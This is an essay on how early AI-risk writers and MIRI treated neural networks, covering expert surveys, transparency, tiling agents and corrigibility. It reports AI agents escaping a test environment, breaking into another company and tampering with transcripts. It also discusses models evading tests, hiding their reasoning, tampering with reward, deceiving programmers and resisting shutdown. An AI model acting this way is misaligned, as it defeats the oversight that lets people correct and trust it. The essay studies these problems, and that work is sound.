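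Sotala and Yampolskiy thought computers might already be fast enough for general AI. They quoted estimates of the brain's capacity of 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second (Moravec) and 10<sup>17</sup> (Bostrom), against 10<sup>16</sup> for the fastest supercomputer of November 2012, but warned that the units are not directly comparable. They thought the field still lacked software with both the brain's general learning ability and its capacity to scale up. Advocates of deep learning were beginning to claim that their methods had both to some degree.

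### What the experts expected

The survey in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows how unusual these views were. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they sent four groups a questionnaire about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. This is close to AGI, but they chose a new term to avoid associations with any particular camp.

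| Group | When polled | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
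| All | | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The overall median was 2022 for a 10 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. On average, respondents gave a 31 percent chance that the long-run result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, although the most-cited authors gave 21 percent. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

The survey's sample leans towards people who took AGI seriously. Attendees of the AGI conferences supplied 42 percent of the replies, and Müller and Bostrom, who wrote the survey, had organised or hosted the events from which the first two groups came. Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether non-respondents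 held different views.

Before estimating when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, respondents chose the research approaches they thought might contribute the most to it. They could select as many of the 17 options as they liked.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Methods drawn from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
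| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows of yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Neural networks came fourth, only about 14 people behind cognitive science and well ahead of logic-based systems. An integrated cognitive architecture combines components such as memory, perception and planning in one system. An embodied system learns and acts through a body, usually a robot's.

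Respondents ticked between four and five options on average, so the shares show how many people considered each approach important, rather than which one they considered most promising. Müller and Bostrom called the list an "eclectic mix" and attached little significance to the particular options, which they had included partly to get people thinking before they chose a date. The categories also overlapped, and neither deep learning nor machine learning was an option. Someone who believed in deep learning could have ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets, and the published totals don't show how many people chose all three.

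Müller and Bostrom dated the questionnaire September 2012, so they drew up the options before the ImageNet result. The first group answered within weeks of that result and the most-cited authors about seven months later, before anyone had seen DQN. The survey therefore records opinion from about when neural networks began to take over, before most people outside computer vision had much reason to change their minds. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the computer scientist Bart Selman found recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning". His examples were IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, self-driving cars and machine learning in general. He thought big data, more computing power, sensors and AI techniques were together speeding up the field, and he didn't single out neural networks.

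### Whether the risk writers departed from expert opinion

The papers mostly agreed with the survey about the sources of progress. Muehlhauser and Salamon's list, written before the survey, includes psychology, neuroscience, hardware and datasets, and mentions neural networks with approval. All of these are close to the survey's more popular answers. The list has no separate entry for integrated cognitive architectures, but Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed two of them, LIDA and OpenCog, at about the same length as neural networks. The dates were similar too. Muehlhauser was not confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. This is consistent with the survey, in which the median estimates were 27 years for a 50 percent chance of AI and 62 years for a 90 percent chance.

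The clearest difference is over whole brain emulation, where the risk writers agreed with AGI conference attendees and not with leading AI researchers. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave it several pages, and in *Superintelligence* Bostrom treated it as one of the main routes. Among the conference attendees, 46 percent ticked emulation, but none of the 29 most-cited authors did. If one in ten of all such authors had favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would still include no supporters about one time in twenty. But the gap from 46 percent is much too large to put down to chance.

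The survey gives less support to the idea that the risk writers were unusually attached to logic. About a fifth of the experts ticked logic-based systems, and none of the four texts recommends them as the way to build an AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy did want formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as keeping its goals when it rewrites itself. They called it the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe, but admitted that it might be impossible for something as complicated as human values. Someone can want formal verification for safety and still expect others to build AGI out of neural networks.

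They wrote little about the safety of neural networks, which is harder to excuse. A forecaster who failed to pick the winner in 2013 can fairly say that the experts hadn't picked one either. But people working on safety have to prepare for routes that are only likely, and four in ten respondents thought neural networks would be among the main contributors. Sotala and Yampolskiy could reply that they were reviewing what others had proposed, and that hardly anyone had proposed anything about neural networks. Their survey cites more than 300 works but only two lines of research on neural networks that learn right from wrong.

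## The argument that opaque methods are unsafe

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote little about the safety of neural networks. In August 2013, less than a year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, Muehlhauser addressed part of the question in a MIRI blog post, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. He set out the argument that people should hesitate to trust a dangerous job to a system whose workings they can't follow. He presented this as "one common view", not as his own position or a consensus, and then raised doubts about it.

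### Muehlhauser's argument

The argument begins with black-box testing, in which people feed a system inputs and watch the outputs without looking inside. Good results are some evidence that the system will behave well, but testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, and a program that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. If the system is transparent, meaning that people can understand why it does what it does by inspecting it, they can also reason about inputs that nobody has tried.

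Access to a system's internals doesn't make the system transparent. Muehlhauser noted that a computer copy of a human brain, if someone could make one today, would still be mostly a black box, even though its owners could look up every bit of it. The same is true of the weights in a neural network.

The next step in the argument is that the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent. Muehlhauser quoted a 2009 work by Nusser, who classed neural networks as accurate but hard to interpret, and rule systems, decision trees and linear models as easy to interpret but usually less accurate. Muehlhauser counted neural networks among AI's most powerful methods, but thought that builders of safety-critical systems, above all AGI, should put reliability ahead of capability. He suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque ones more transparent.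 A year later, Bostrom also preferred routes to AGI that would force people to understand what they were building.

Muehlhauser compared machine learning, evolutionary algorithms and logic-based systems. From machine learning he mainly discussed neural networks, which he described as typically black boxes. Evolutionary algorithms randomly alter and recombine candidate solutions and keep the ones that score best. This can produce long programs full of irrelevant parts, and it is sometimes almost impossible to find the part that solves the problem. In a logic-based system, people can check whether the written statements conflict. Some of these systems also allow formal verification, which engineers had already used on flight control, pacemaker and other software.

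He did not recommend that everyone return to logic. Formal methods are slow and difficult, and a proof covers only the conditions its writers anticipated, while a robot outdoors will meet others. In one project often cited as a major application of formal methods, engineers had used them on only about a tenth of the system.

Muehlhauser wrote only two sentences about deep learning. He called it another popular technique that tends not to be transparent, and said that, like neural networks, it was inspired by parts of the brain. He wrote as if deep learning and neural networks were separate methods, which they aren't, and he didn't mention AlexNet. Most of his technical sources on neural networks date from 1996 to 2009, and his fullest descriptions of their opacity come from 1999 and 2005. Their age does little to weaken the claim about opacity, since a network with more weights is hardly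 easier to interpret. But the post didn't show how quickly neural networks were improving, or how much capability people would soon have to give up to avoid them.

The passage closest to later research is in a footnote. Muehlhauser reported that Ng had shown in 2011 how to get a sense of what a unit in a network has learned by finding the input that would activate it most strongly.

Muehlhauser left three questions open. The first was how transparency changes with scale. Two hundred logical rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure whether the same would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. The second was whether labels such as "logic-based" reliably predict transparency, because the same probabilistic model can be written in logic or as a Bayesian network. The third was how much transparency depends on the system itself and how much on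 the quality of the interface people use to inspect it.

### The loan application

Muehlhauser relied on *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote for a Cambridge handbook, for the contrast between neural networks and more readable learning methods. They imagined a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the algorithm never sees anyone's race. But the algorithm's approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily, and in a test with ten equally qualified applicants, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

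Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined a lawsuit over a bank's use of an algorithm to judge applicants. They wrote that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of simulated evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it judges applicants as it does. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network, an auditor might discover that it uses addresses to pick out people who were born or used to live in poor areas. Muehlhauser quoted the passage but cut the bank and the applicants, which turned a remark about one imagined lawsuit into a general statement about neural networks.

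The example is weaker than it looks, because the ten test applications reveal the discrimination without anyone having to look inside the algorithm. An auditor might even find the cause by submitting the same application twice with different past addresses. Inspection matters more when nobody knows what to test for, a case Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed later in the chapter. An AGI would act in situations its designers had never imagined. The designers could not check its behaviour in each one, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do.

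### The network that learned the weather

Yudkowsky used a more vivid example in a blog post and a book chapter, both from 2008. The US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classifies all 100 photographs they had kept back for testing. But it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story reappeared in the abridged chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Yudkowsky warned in the blog post that it might not be true and that he had never found an original source.

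The story dates back to at least 1992, when Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who later called Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire a waste of time, told it as a "legend" in an article. He also told it in almost the same words in a book that year, but left out the word "legend", as Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015).

Gwern Branwen spent years looking for the source of the tank story and collected the results in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Writers had repeated the story in computing textbooks, a chemistry article and *The New York Times*, but their details conflicted. Depending on the version, the network distinguishes tanks from trees, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood, and it relies on clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. One man remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. Branwen couldn't trace any of the versions to a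 report of the experiment.

Branwen concluded that the tank story probably grew out of a question at a conference. In February 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky, who posted the email in the LessWrong thread *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He had stood up and suggested that the network was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had checked. Branwen guessed that the talk concerned a system Kanal and Randall had built in the early 1960s to find tanks in aerial photographs. Their processing removed overall brightness from the images, and Kanal remembered the system working well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If Branwen's guess is right, the original network probably did not make the mistake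 described in the story.

Similar mistakes do happen. Branwen quoted the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. The trained classifier was surprisingly accurate, but its answers were based on bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day, and not on the insects. Dietterich discovered this from a saliency map, an image that shows which parts of a picture influenced the answer. This example supports Muehlhauser's advice better than the tank story does, because a tool for looking inside an opaque method exposed an error despite good test results.

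However, the fault lay in how people had taken the photographs, not in the use of a neural network. Fernando Pereira made this point in a 1994 online discussion titled "neural redlining" (redlining means refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods). Any model trained on data can go wrong in this way, including the decision trees and Bayesian models that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought easier to inspect. Branwen thought people should stop telling the tank story because it leads them to expect obvious, faintly comic failures, when a system very good at pursuing a badly chosen goal would be more dangerous.

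### Replies from LessWrong and from an engineer

Muehlhauser invited comments on LessWrong under the title *Transparency in safety-critical systems*. One reader thought he risked losing sight of the goal of safety. This reader argued that a sufficiently complex system might be impossible to validate even if it was transparent, so designers should aim for things that are easy to check. Checking that a list is in order, for example, is easier than sorting it. Another reader replied that formal verification means proving each part correct and then the combination, which nobody can do without access to the parts.

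A commenter with more faith in black-box testing argued that access to source code makes reviewers worse at their job. Names and comments in the code suggest what each piece is for, so reviewers don't test whether it does that. The commenter thought it would be better for two teams to write the same program separately and test each other's version without seeing the code. Someone replied with the example of quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists. On random lists of a million items it takes about 20 million steps, and a thousand tests would probably show nothing unusual. On rare lists it takes about a trillion. An attacker who reads the program can construct such a list and bring the system to a halt.

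In the shortest comment, a reader asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a Friendly AI. Nobody in the thread answered. This objection is the most serious, since money spent on transparent methods makes AGI safer only if someone can build AGI with them.

Another reader suggested calling a system transparent if people can write valid proofs about its behavior, and a black box otherwise. Work by Armando Tacchella, an engineer at the University of Genoa, shows that transparency and provability can differ. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (2014), he told Muehlhauser how he and Luca Pulina had proved that the output of a small trained network would always stay within safe limits. The smooth functions inside such a network make an exact check impossible in general, so they replaced the network with a cruder version that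 works with ranges of numbers, built so that the range always contains the true output.

For example, suppose two units both output $x$, a number between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0. A check that uses only the range of each output allows a difference anywhere from −1 to 1, so it can't confirm a safety limit of ±0.6. If the check treats values of $x$ below and above 0.5 separately, the difference stays between −0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, which proves that the limit holds. When the crude version breaks a limit, Tacchella and Pulina try the suspect inputs on the real network. This either reveals a real fault or shows that the alarm was false, in which case they repeat the check with a finer version. The process may never finish, though in practice it often did.

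This gives a guarantee for every permitted input, which testing can't provide. But Tacchella said it gave no insight into which rule any particular unit follows, so people can prove something about a network without being able to interpret it. The method also needs a limit expressed in numbers, and nobody knows how to express "does not harm people" that way. Tacchella didn't think checks before release would be enough for highly autonomous robots. He expected engineers to add monitors that detect unsafe conditions while the robot is running.

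### Interpretability research in 2025 and 2026

The claim that testing from outside gives limited assurance has held up, partly because models may now be able to detect tests, a reason Muehlhauser didn't mention. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, named Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Developers also read the reasoning that models write before answering, but this may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

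An incident in July 2026 provides evidence on both sides. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and didn't examine the main model's internal activity. METR, one of the investigating groups, found that the agents had tampered with about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Yet OpenAI said that its present system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. This suggests that observation from outside can catch a good deal when it is running.

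The advice to invest in transparent methods fared worse. The leading general-purpose models are all neural networks, so the LessWrong reader who doubted that transparent programs could be powerful enough has been right so far. Researchers instead worked on the other half of Muehlhauser's advice, which was to make opaque methods clearer. Many hoped to reverse-engineer trained networks completely, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

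That hope has faded at two leading laboratories, DeepMind and Anthropic. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues at DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. Nanda had already said, in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he saw no realistic way to provide the robust guarantees some people wanted. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarised the new aim as picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time. A year after the DeepMind announcement, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

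Partial understanding has proved useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a way to turn the numbers inside Claude into text. As *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* explains, one model writes a paragraph describing a list $h$ of these numbers, and another tries to rebuild the list from the paragraph alone. Training minimizes the squared difference between $h$ and the rebuilt list, so the paragraph has to preserve the information. Lindsey reported that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, somewhat as Tacchella had expected for robots, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence. A critic objected in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* that the writing model can invent thoughts that Claude isn't having, and that nobody can trace a statement back to particular numbers.

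Better tools can reveal more of the same network, which bears on Muehlhauser's question about interfaces. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, mainly by discarding data that gave poor readings. The improved method recovered more of the steps in the model's reasoning. But a tool can also show things that aren't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, pointed out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to an experiment in which a brain scanner seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The LessWrong commenter therefore had reason to worry that reviewers would see what they expected to see, but testing the tools is a better response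 to that worry than giving them up.

Some researchers now think that neural networks were never as opaque as people believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most individual units are understandable, even in models with trillions of weights. Almost none of the units in the last layer of a widely studied early image network made sense, but 99 to 100 percent did after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis, and testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, cautioned that nobody knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs laboratories have not published. If Cammarata is right, Muehlhauser had good reason to doubt that broad labels predict transparency, since two neural networks of the same size can differ so much.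 Nobody has built a rule-based system with abilities like those of today's networks, so the comparison between 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes is still open.

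## MIRI's technical research agenda

MIRI's researchers worked on mathematical problems about AIs that nobody yet knew how to build. They wanted to know how an AI could safely create a more capable one, how to make an AI let people switch it off, and how an AI could learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) brought these problems together in a research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the agenda to the public on 23 December, a year after DeepMind's first Atari paper.

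### How an agent could trust its successor

The earliest of these papers is about an AI that replaces itself. Yudkowsky (2013) announced a draft of about 20,000 words, aimed at mathematicians, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He and Herreshoff had done the research and refined it at two MIRI workshops. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which can approve another, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

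A hypothetical program runs a power station and acts only if it can first prove, from a fixed set of axioms and rules called $T$, that the station will stay safe. Engineers offer to replace it with a faster program that follows the same policy and also uses $T$. The old program must decide whether to hand over control.

A program deciding whether to build a smarter successor needs a general argument that the successor will be safe. It can't work out everything the successor will do, because a successor whose every move it could predict would not be any smarter. The general argument is that the successor acts only when the formal system $T$ proves that the action is safe, and whatever $T$ proves is true, so whatever the successor does will be safe.

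The difficult step is the claim that whatever $T$ proves is true. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ might be "if the new program opens this valve, the station stays safe". The old program can use only $T$, so it needs $T$ to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, meaning that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. According to Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, $T$ can prove this only if it can also prove $\varphi$ itself. The old program therefore again has to check the new one's actions one at a time.

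The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $L$ that means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $\varphi$". Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ also proves that it proves $L$, and combining this with $L$ gives a proof of $\varphi$. This argument can be carried out within $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then it proves $\Box L \to \varphi$. This is what $L$ means, so $T$ proves $L$, and therefore $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the theorem shows that a proof system that can prove its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

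An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true, and so on. A program that uses $T_3$ can approve one that uses $T_2$, which can approve one that uses $T_1$, which can approve one that uses $T_0$, where the series ends. Starting from $T_{1000}$ only delays the end, and each program can prove less than the one before, even though the machines are supposed to be improving. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this obstacle, but they thought these solved only part of the underlying problem.

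The agent in this problem has explicit axioms and an explicit goal, and decides for itself whether to build a successor. AlexNet and DQN had no axioms, and their developers decided when to train a new version. Soares and Fallenstein knew that practical agents would reason with probabilities rather than formal logic. They started with logic partly because people use it when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and an AI might do the same before a risky change to itself. They also reported that many of the same obstacles appeared in early attempts to combine logic with probability. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing resources, so the difficulty also applies to agents with limited time to search for proofs.

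A critic on LessWrong objected that people routinely prove facts about programs, even though in theory no method can do so for every program. The critic thought MIRI should have explained why existing tools, or improved ones, would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda contains a partial answer. They accepted that existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but thought that verifying an artificial general that has to run a whole war was a different problem. The critic could still be right that the obstacle would seldom matter in practice, since the agenda has no example of a working system that ran into it. Some researchers have kept working on the problem, and LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists posts from as late as November 2024.

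### Why they studied idealised agents

Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to explain their interest in idealised agents. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to follow every possible move and reply to the end of the game, then work backwards from the results to find the best move. No computer can build this full tree of possibilities, but Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be very hard to design a reliable chess program, or to justify confidence in its shortcuts, without first understanding the tree.

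They wanted a similar account of general intelligence, and cited a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as a preliminary attempt:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The score $\Upsilon$ of an agent $\pi$ is a weighted sum over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each environment has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program and about one in a million for a 20-bit program, so simple environments count for much more. The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI, which no real computer could run. AIXI is an ideal Bayesian agent, meaning that it updates its beliefs perfectly on evidence and picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible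 outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

AIXI and a perfect chess player both need far more computing power than anyone will ever have, but Soares and Fallenstein did not argue for assuming unlimited computing power for its own sake. One of their six topics, logical uncertainty, is about reasoners that lack the time to work out everything that follows from what they know. For example, someone may know exactly how a complicated machine of ramps and levers inside a box is built and still be unable to work out which of two chutes a ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

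The comparison with chess fits AlphaGo, which searched a tree of moves with neural networks to guide it, better than AlexNet, which learned to recognise leopards without anyone having first described an ideal solution. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that practice often comes before theory, and thought that shortcuts might even produce a smarter-than-human system that works "for reasons we don't quite understand". That is a fair description of deep learning, although they didn't name it. They wanted the theory to come first because they thought it unlikely that anyone could align such a system.

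### Learned systems in the papers

The agenda does not mention neural networks, deep learning, AlexNet or DQN, and neither does the body of a later, retitled version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). The original bibliography includes only one paper from a machine learning conference, and it dates from 2000. But in several places Soares and Fallenstein discussed systems that learn or evolve.

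Soares and Fallenstein's first example is an evolutionary algorithm that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. It was meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have led to this solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good behaviour in tests is not enough, because a capable system may find strategies its designers never imagined. DQN's tunnel through the wall in Breakout is a harmless example of such a strategy.

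MIRI's agenda also discussed reinforcement learning, in connection with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It warned, as Sotala and Yampolskiy had, that a powerful agent could take control of the source of its reward. The agent might tamper with a game's screen instead of playing. Punishing it for trying would only give it a reason to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. DQN would have been an obvious illustration, since it learned from a screen and a score, and Legg had co-founded the company that built it.

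Soares and Fallenstein came closest to discussing AlexNet in the agenda when they wrote that nobody could realistically write a rule that identifies cats in images, but that people could specify a system that learns to do so. They thought an AI might learn human values in a similar way, from examples of good and bad outcomes. Soares discussed this idea further in "The Value Learning Problem" (2015).

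A system that learns values from examples can learn the wrong ones. Suppose the training data labels happy people as good and needlessly suffering people as bad. The simplest pattern that fits may be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, so the AI might fill the world with smiling mechanical dolls. The insect classifier that learned to recognise bubbles made the same kind of mistake. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that notices when its training data doesn't show whether a difference matters, and asks. It should also recognise that people care a lot about whether the figures are really human and very little about whether there is a breeze. They thought a good start was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from a person's behaviour what reward the person is pursuing. This part of the agenda applies directly to neural networks, though it doesn't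 mention them.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described their agent more abstractly, by its utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. Their test case was a shutdown button. If the agent expects a utility of 10 from continuing to work and 4 from shutting down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. One remedy is to add 6 to the utility of shutting down, so that the agent doesn't care which happens. If the designers add 7 by mistake, it will try to get someone to press the button. Even with exactly 6, the agent has no reason to make sure that other programs it creates will also shut down. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reported that no proposal yet met all the requirements and that the problem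 was still "wide-open".

The problem could arise for any system that pursues goals and understands what the shutdown button does, whether a programmer wrote the goals or training produced them. The remedy is harder to apply to a neural network. Developers can change the training reward, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained network will give shutdown exactly the value they intended, and they have no list of its goals to correct.

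### Whether MIRI bet against neural networks

In later LessWrong discussions, Jacob Cannell, a longtime advocate of brain-inspired AI, argued that MIRI had bet heavily against neural networks and lost. As evidence, he said that MIRI hired people trained in abstract mathematics and philosophy and ignored neuroscience and early deep learning. The record broadly supports this. Mathematicians outnumbered computer scientists at MIRI's 2013 workshops, and the agenda's bibliography is mostly logic, decision theory and philosophy. The hires are weak evidence for 2013, when Yudkowsky was MIRI's only staff researcher.

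Soares and Fallenstein said they chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered especially for alignment, and that people could not safely leave to later AIs. They left out methods for proving programs correct, even though they called these methods "absolutely crucial", because many researchers were already working on them. That reason doesn't explain why they left out the safety of neural networks, which very few people were working on in 2014, although many were working on deep learning.

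The requirement that research make immediate progress is a better explanation. Soares and Fallenstein thought most of the work of aligning real smarter-than-human systems would be difficult, if not impossible, to begin before anyone had a working design. A network that can only play Breakout can't deceive its programmers, so experiments on it might have taught MIRI little about a network that could deceive them. But some useful experiments didn't need an advanced system. Muehlhauser had already described a way to find out what individual units in a network had learned, and MIRI could have put someone to work on that in 2013.

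Yudkowsky denied that MIRI assumed all AIs would be logical. He said that when a problem is too big and confusing to solve all at once, researchers can assume away every obstacle except one and work on that one properly. He and his colleagues chose tiling because they could state it clearly enough for several people to work on it. They used first-order logic even though they knew it represents the real world badly. He made these comments years later, but he had said much the same about first-order logic in the 2013 conversation with Amodei and Steinhardt. Another defender said that MIRI's researchers were asking what people would want from an AI and what might prevent them from getting it, not how to build one, and that those questions apply to neural networks as much as to any other kind of AI.

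In the introduction to the collection, MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI explained that its research concentrated on basic concepts and theory because little was known about the design of future systems. The later version of the agenda says the research concerns problems faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", where the version of December 2014 has only "an intelligent system embedded within reality". The claim to cover nearly every design is therefore clearer in the revision, though the original doesn't contradict it.

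The agenda's example from decision theory supports this defence well. Two identical programs play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Standard causal reasoning treats the other program's choice as fixed, so defecting gains a point either way. But identical programs in identical situations make the same choice, so both get 2 points or both get 1, and cooperating is better. This argument applies to two copies of a trained neural network as well as to two copies of a program that proves theorems. The tiling problem is less general, because it requires an agent that decides by explicit reasoning whether to approve its successor.

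A member of MIRI gave Cannell a different defence and agreed that MIRI had made a bet. Yudkowsky had expected other methods to reach milestones such as Go first. MIRI thought that present-day deep learning could not be aligned, so it had looked for approaches that would be easier to align. It thought the search would probably fail but was worth attempting because so much was at stake.

In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein said that most of the questions they could work on concerned the search for an architecture "which is alignable in the first place". In 2016 Soares described alignable designs as a small target among all possible smarter-than-human AIs. He hoped that MIRI's ideas would lead the developers of the first general AI systems to choose designs that were easier to understand and more reliable than those then in use.

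The two defences have different consequences. If the problems arise for every design, solutions should help people who train neural networks. If MIRI was looking for an alternative to neural networks, its work helps mainly if developers adopt that alternative, which they haven't done so far. The work on corrigibility and value learning fits the defence that the problems are general. Much of the rest, especially tiling, makes more sense as a search for a different kind of AI.

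Cannell is therefore right that MIRI made a bet. Soares and Fallenstein were betting that researchers would have time to develop something easier to understand than neural networks, and that the people building AGI would use it. They were not betting that neural networks would fail, since they allowed that poorly understood methods might produce superintelligence and feared that outcome.

Cannell largely agreed that MIRI had deliberately chosen research more general than any particular route to AGI, but thought this could also be seen as a missed opportunity to study neural networks and the neuroscience of human values. Cannell thought MIRI was very unlikely to succeed, but that it was reasonable for at least one team to try in case the connectionists were wrong. This view is generous to MIRI, because there were so few teams that MIRI's choice left hardly anyone to study the safety of neural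 networks.

Some criticisms go too far. One LessWrong commenter, who had worked on and off in areas close to machine learning since the 1990s but had mostly seen the abstracts of MIRI's papers, compared the papers to Cyc, a long-running attempt to build AI from logical rules. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc for years, and the commenter accepted the correction. The commenter complained more broadly that MIRI expected people to be able to understand most of the inner workings of an intelligent machine. This is closer to the truth, but the agenda presents such understanding as a requirement for safety and explicitly allows that people might build powerful systems without it.

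MIRI's choice of problems also affected who would listen to it. When a LessWrong reader suggested that MIRI study the strengths and weaknesses of modern neural networks, another replied that MIRI had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists, so neural network researchers had little reason to trust its judgment. Open Philanthropy doubted that the agenda would help much with alignment, but still gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016.

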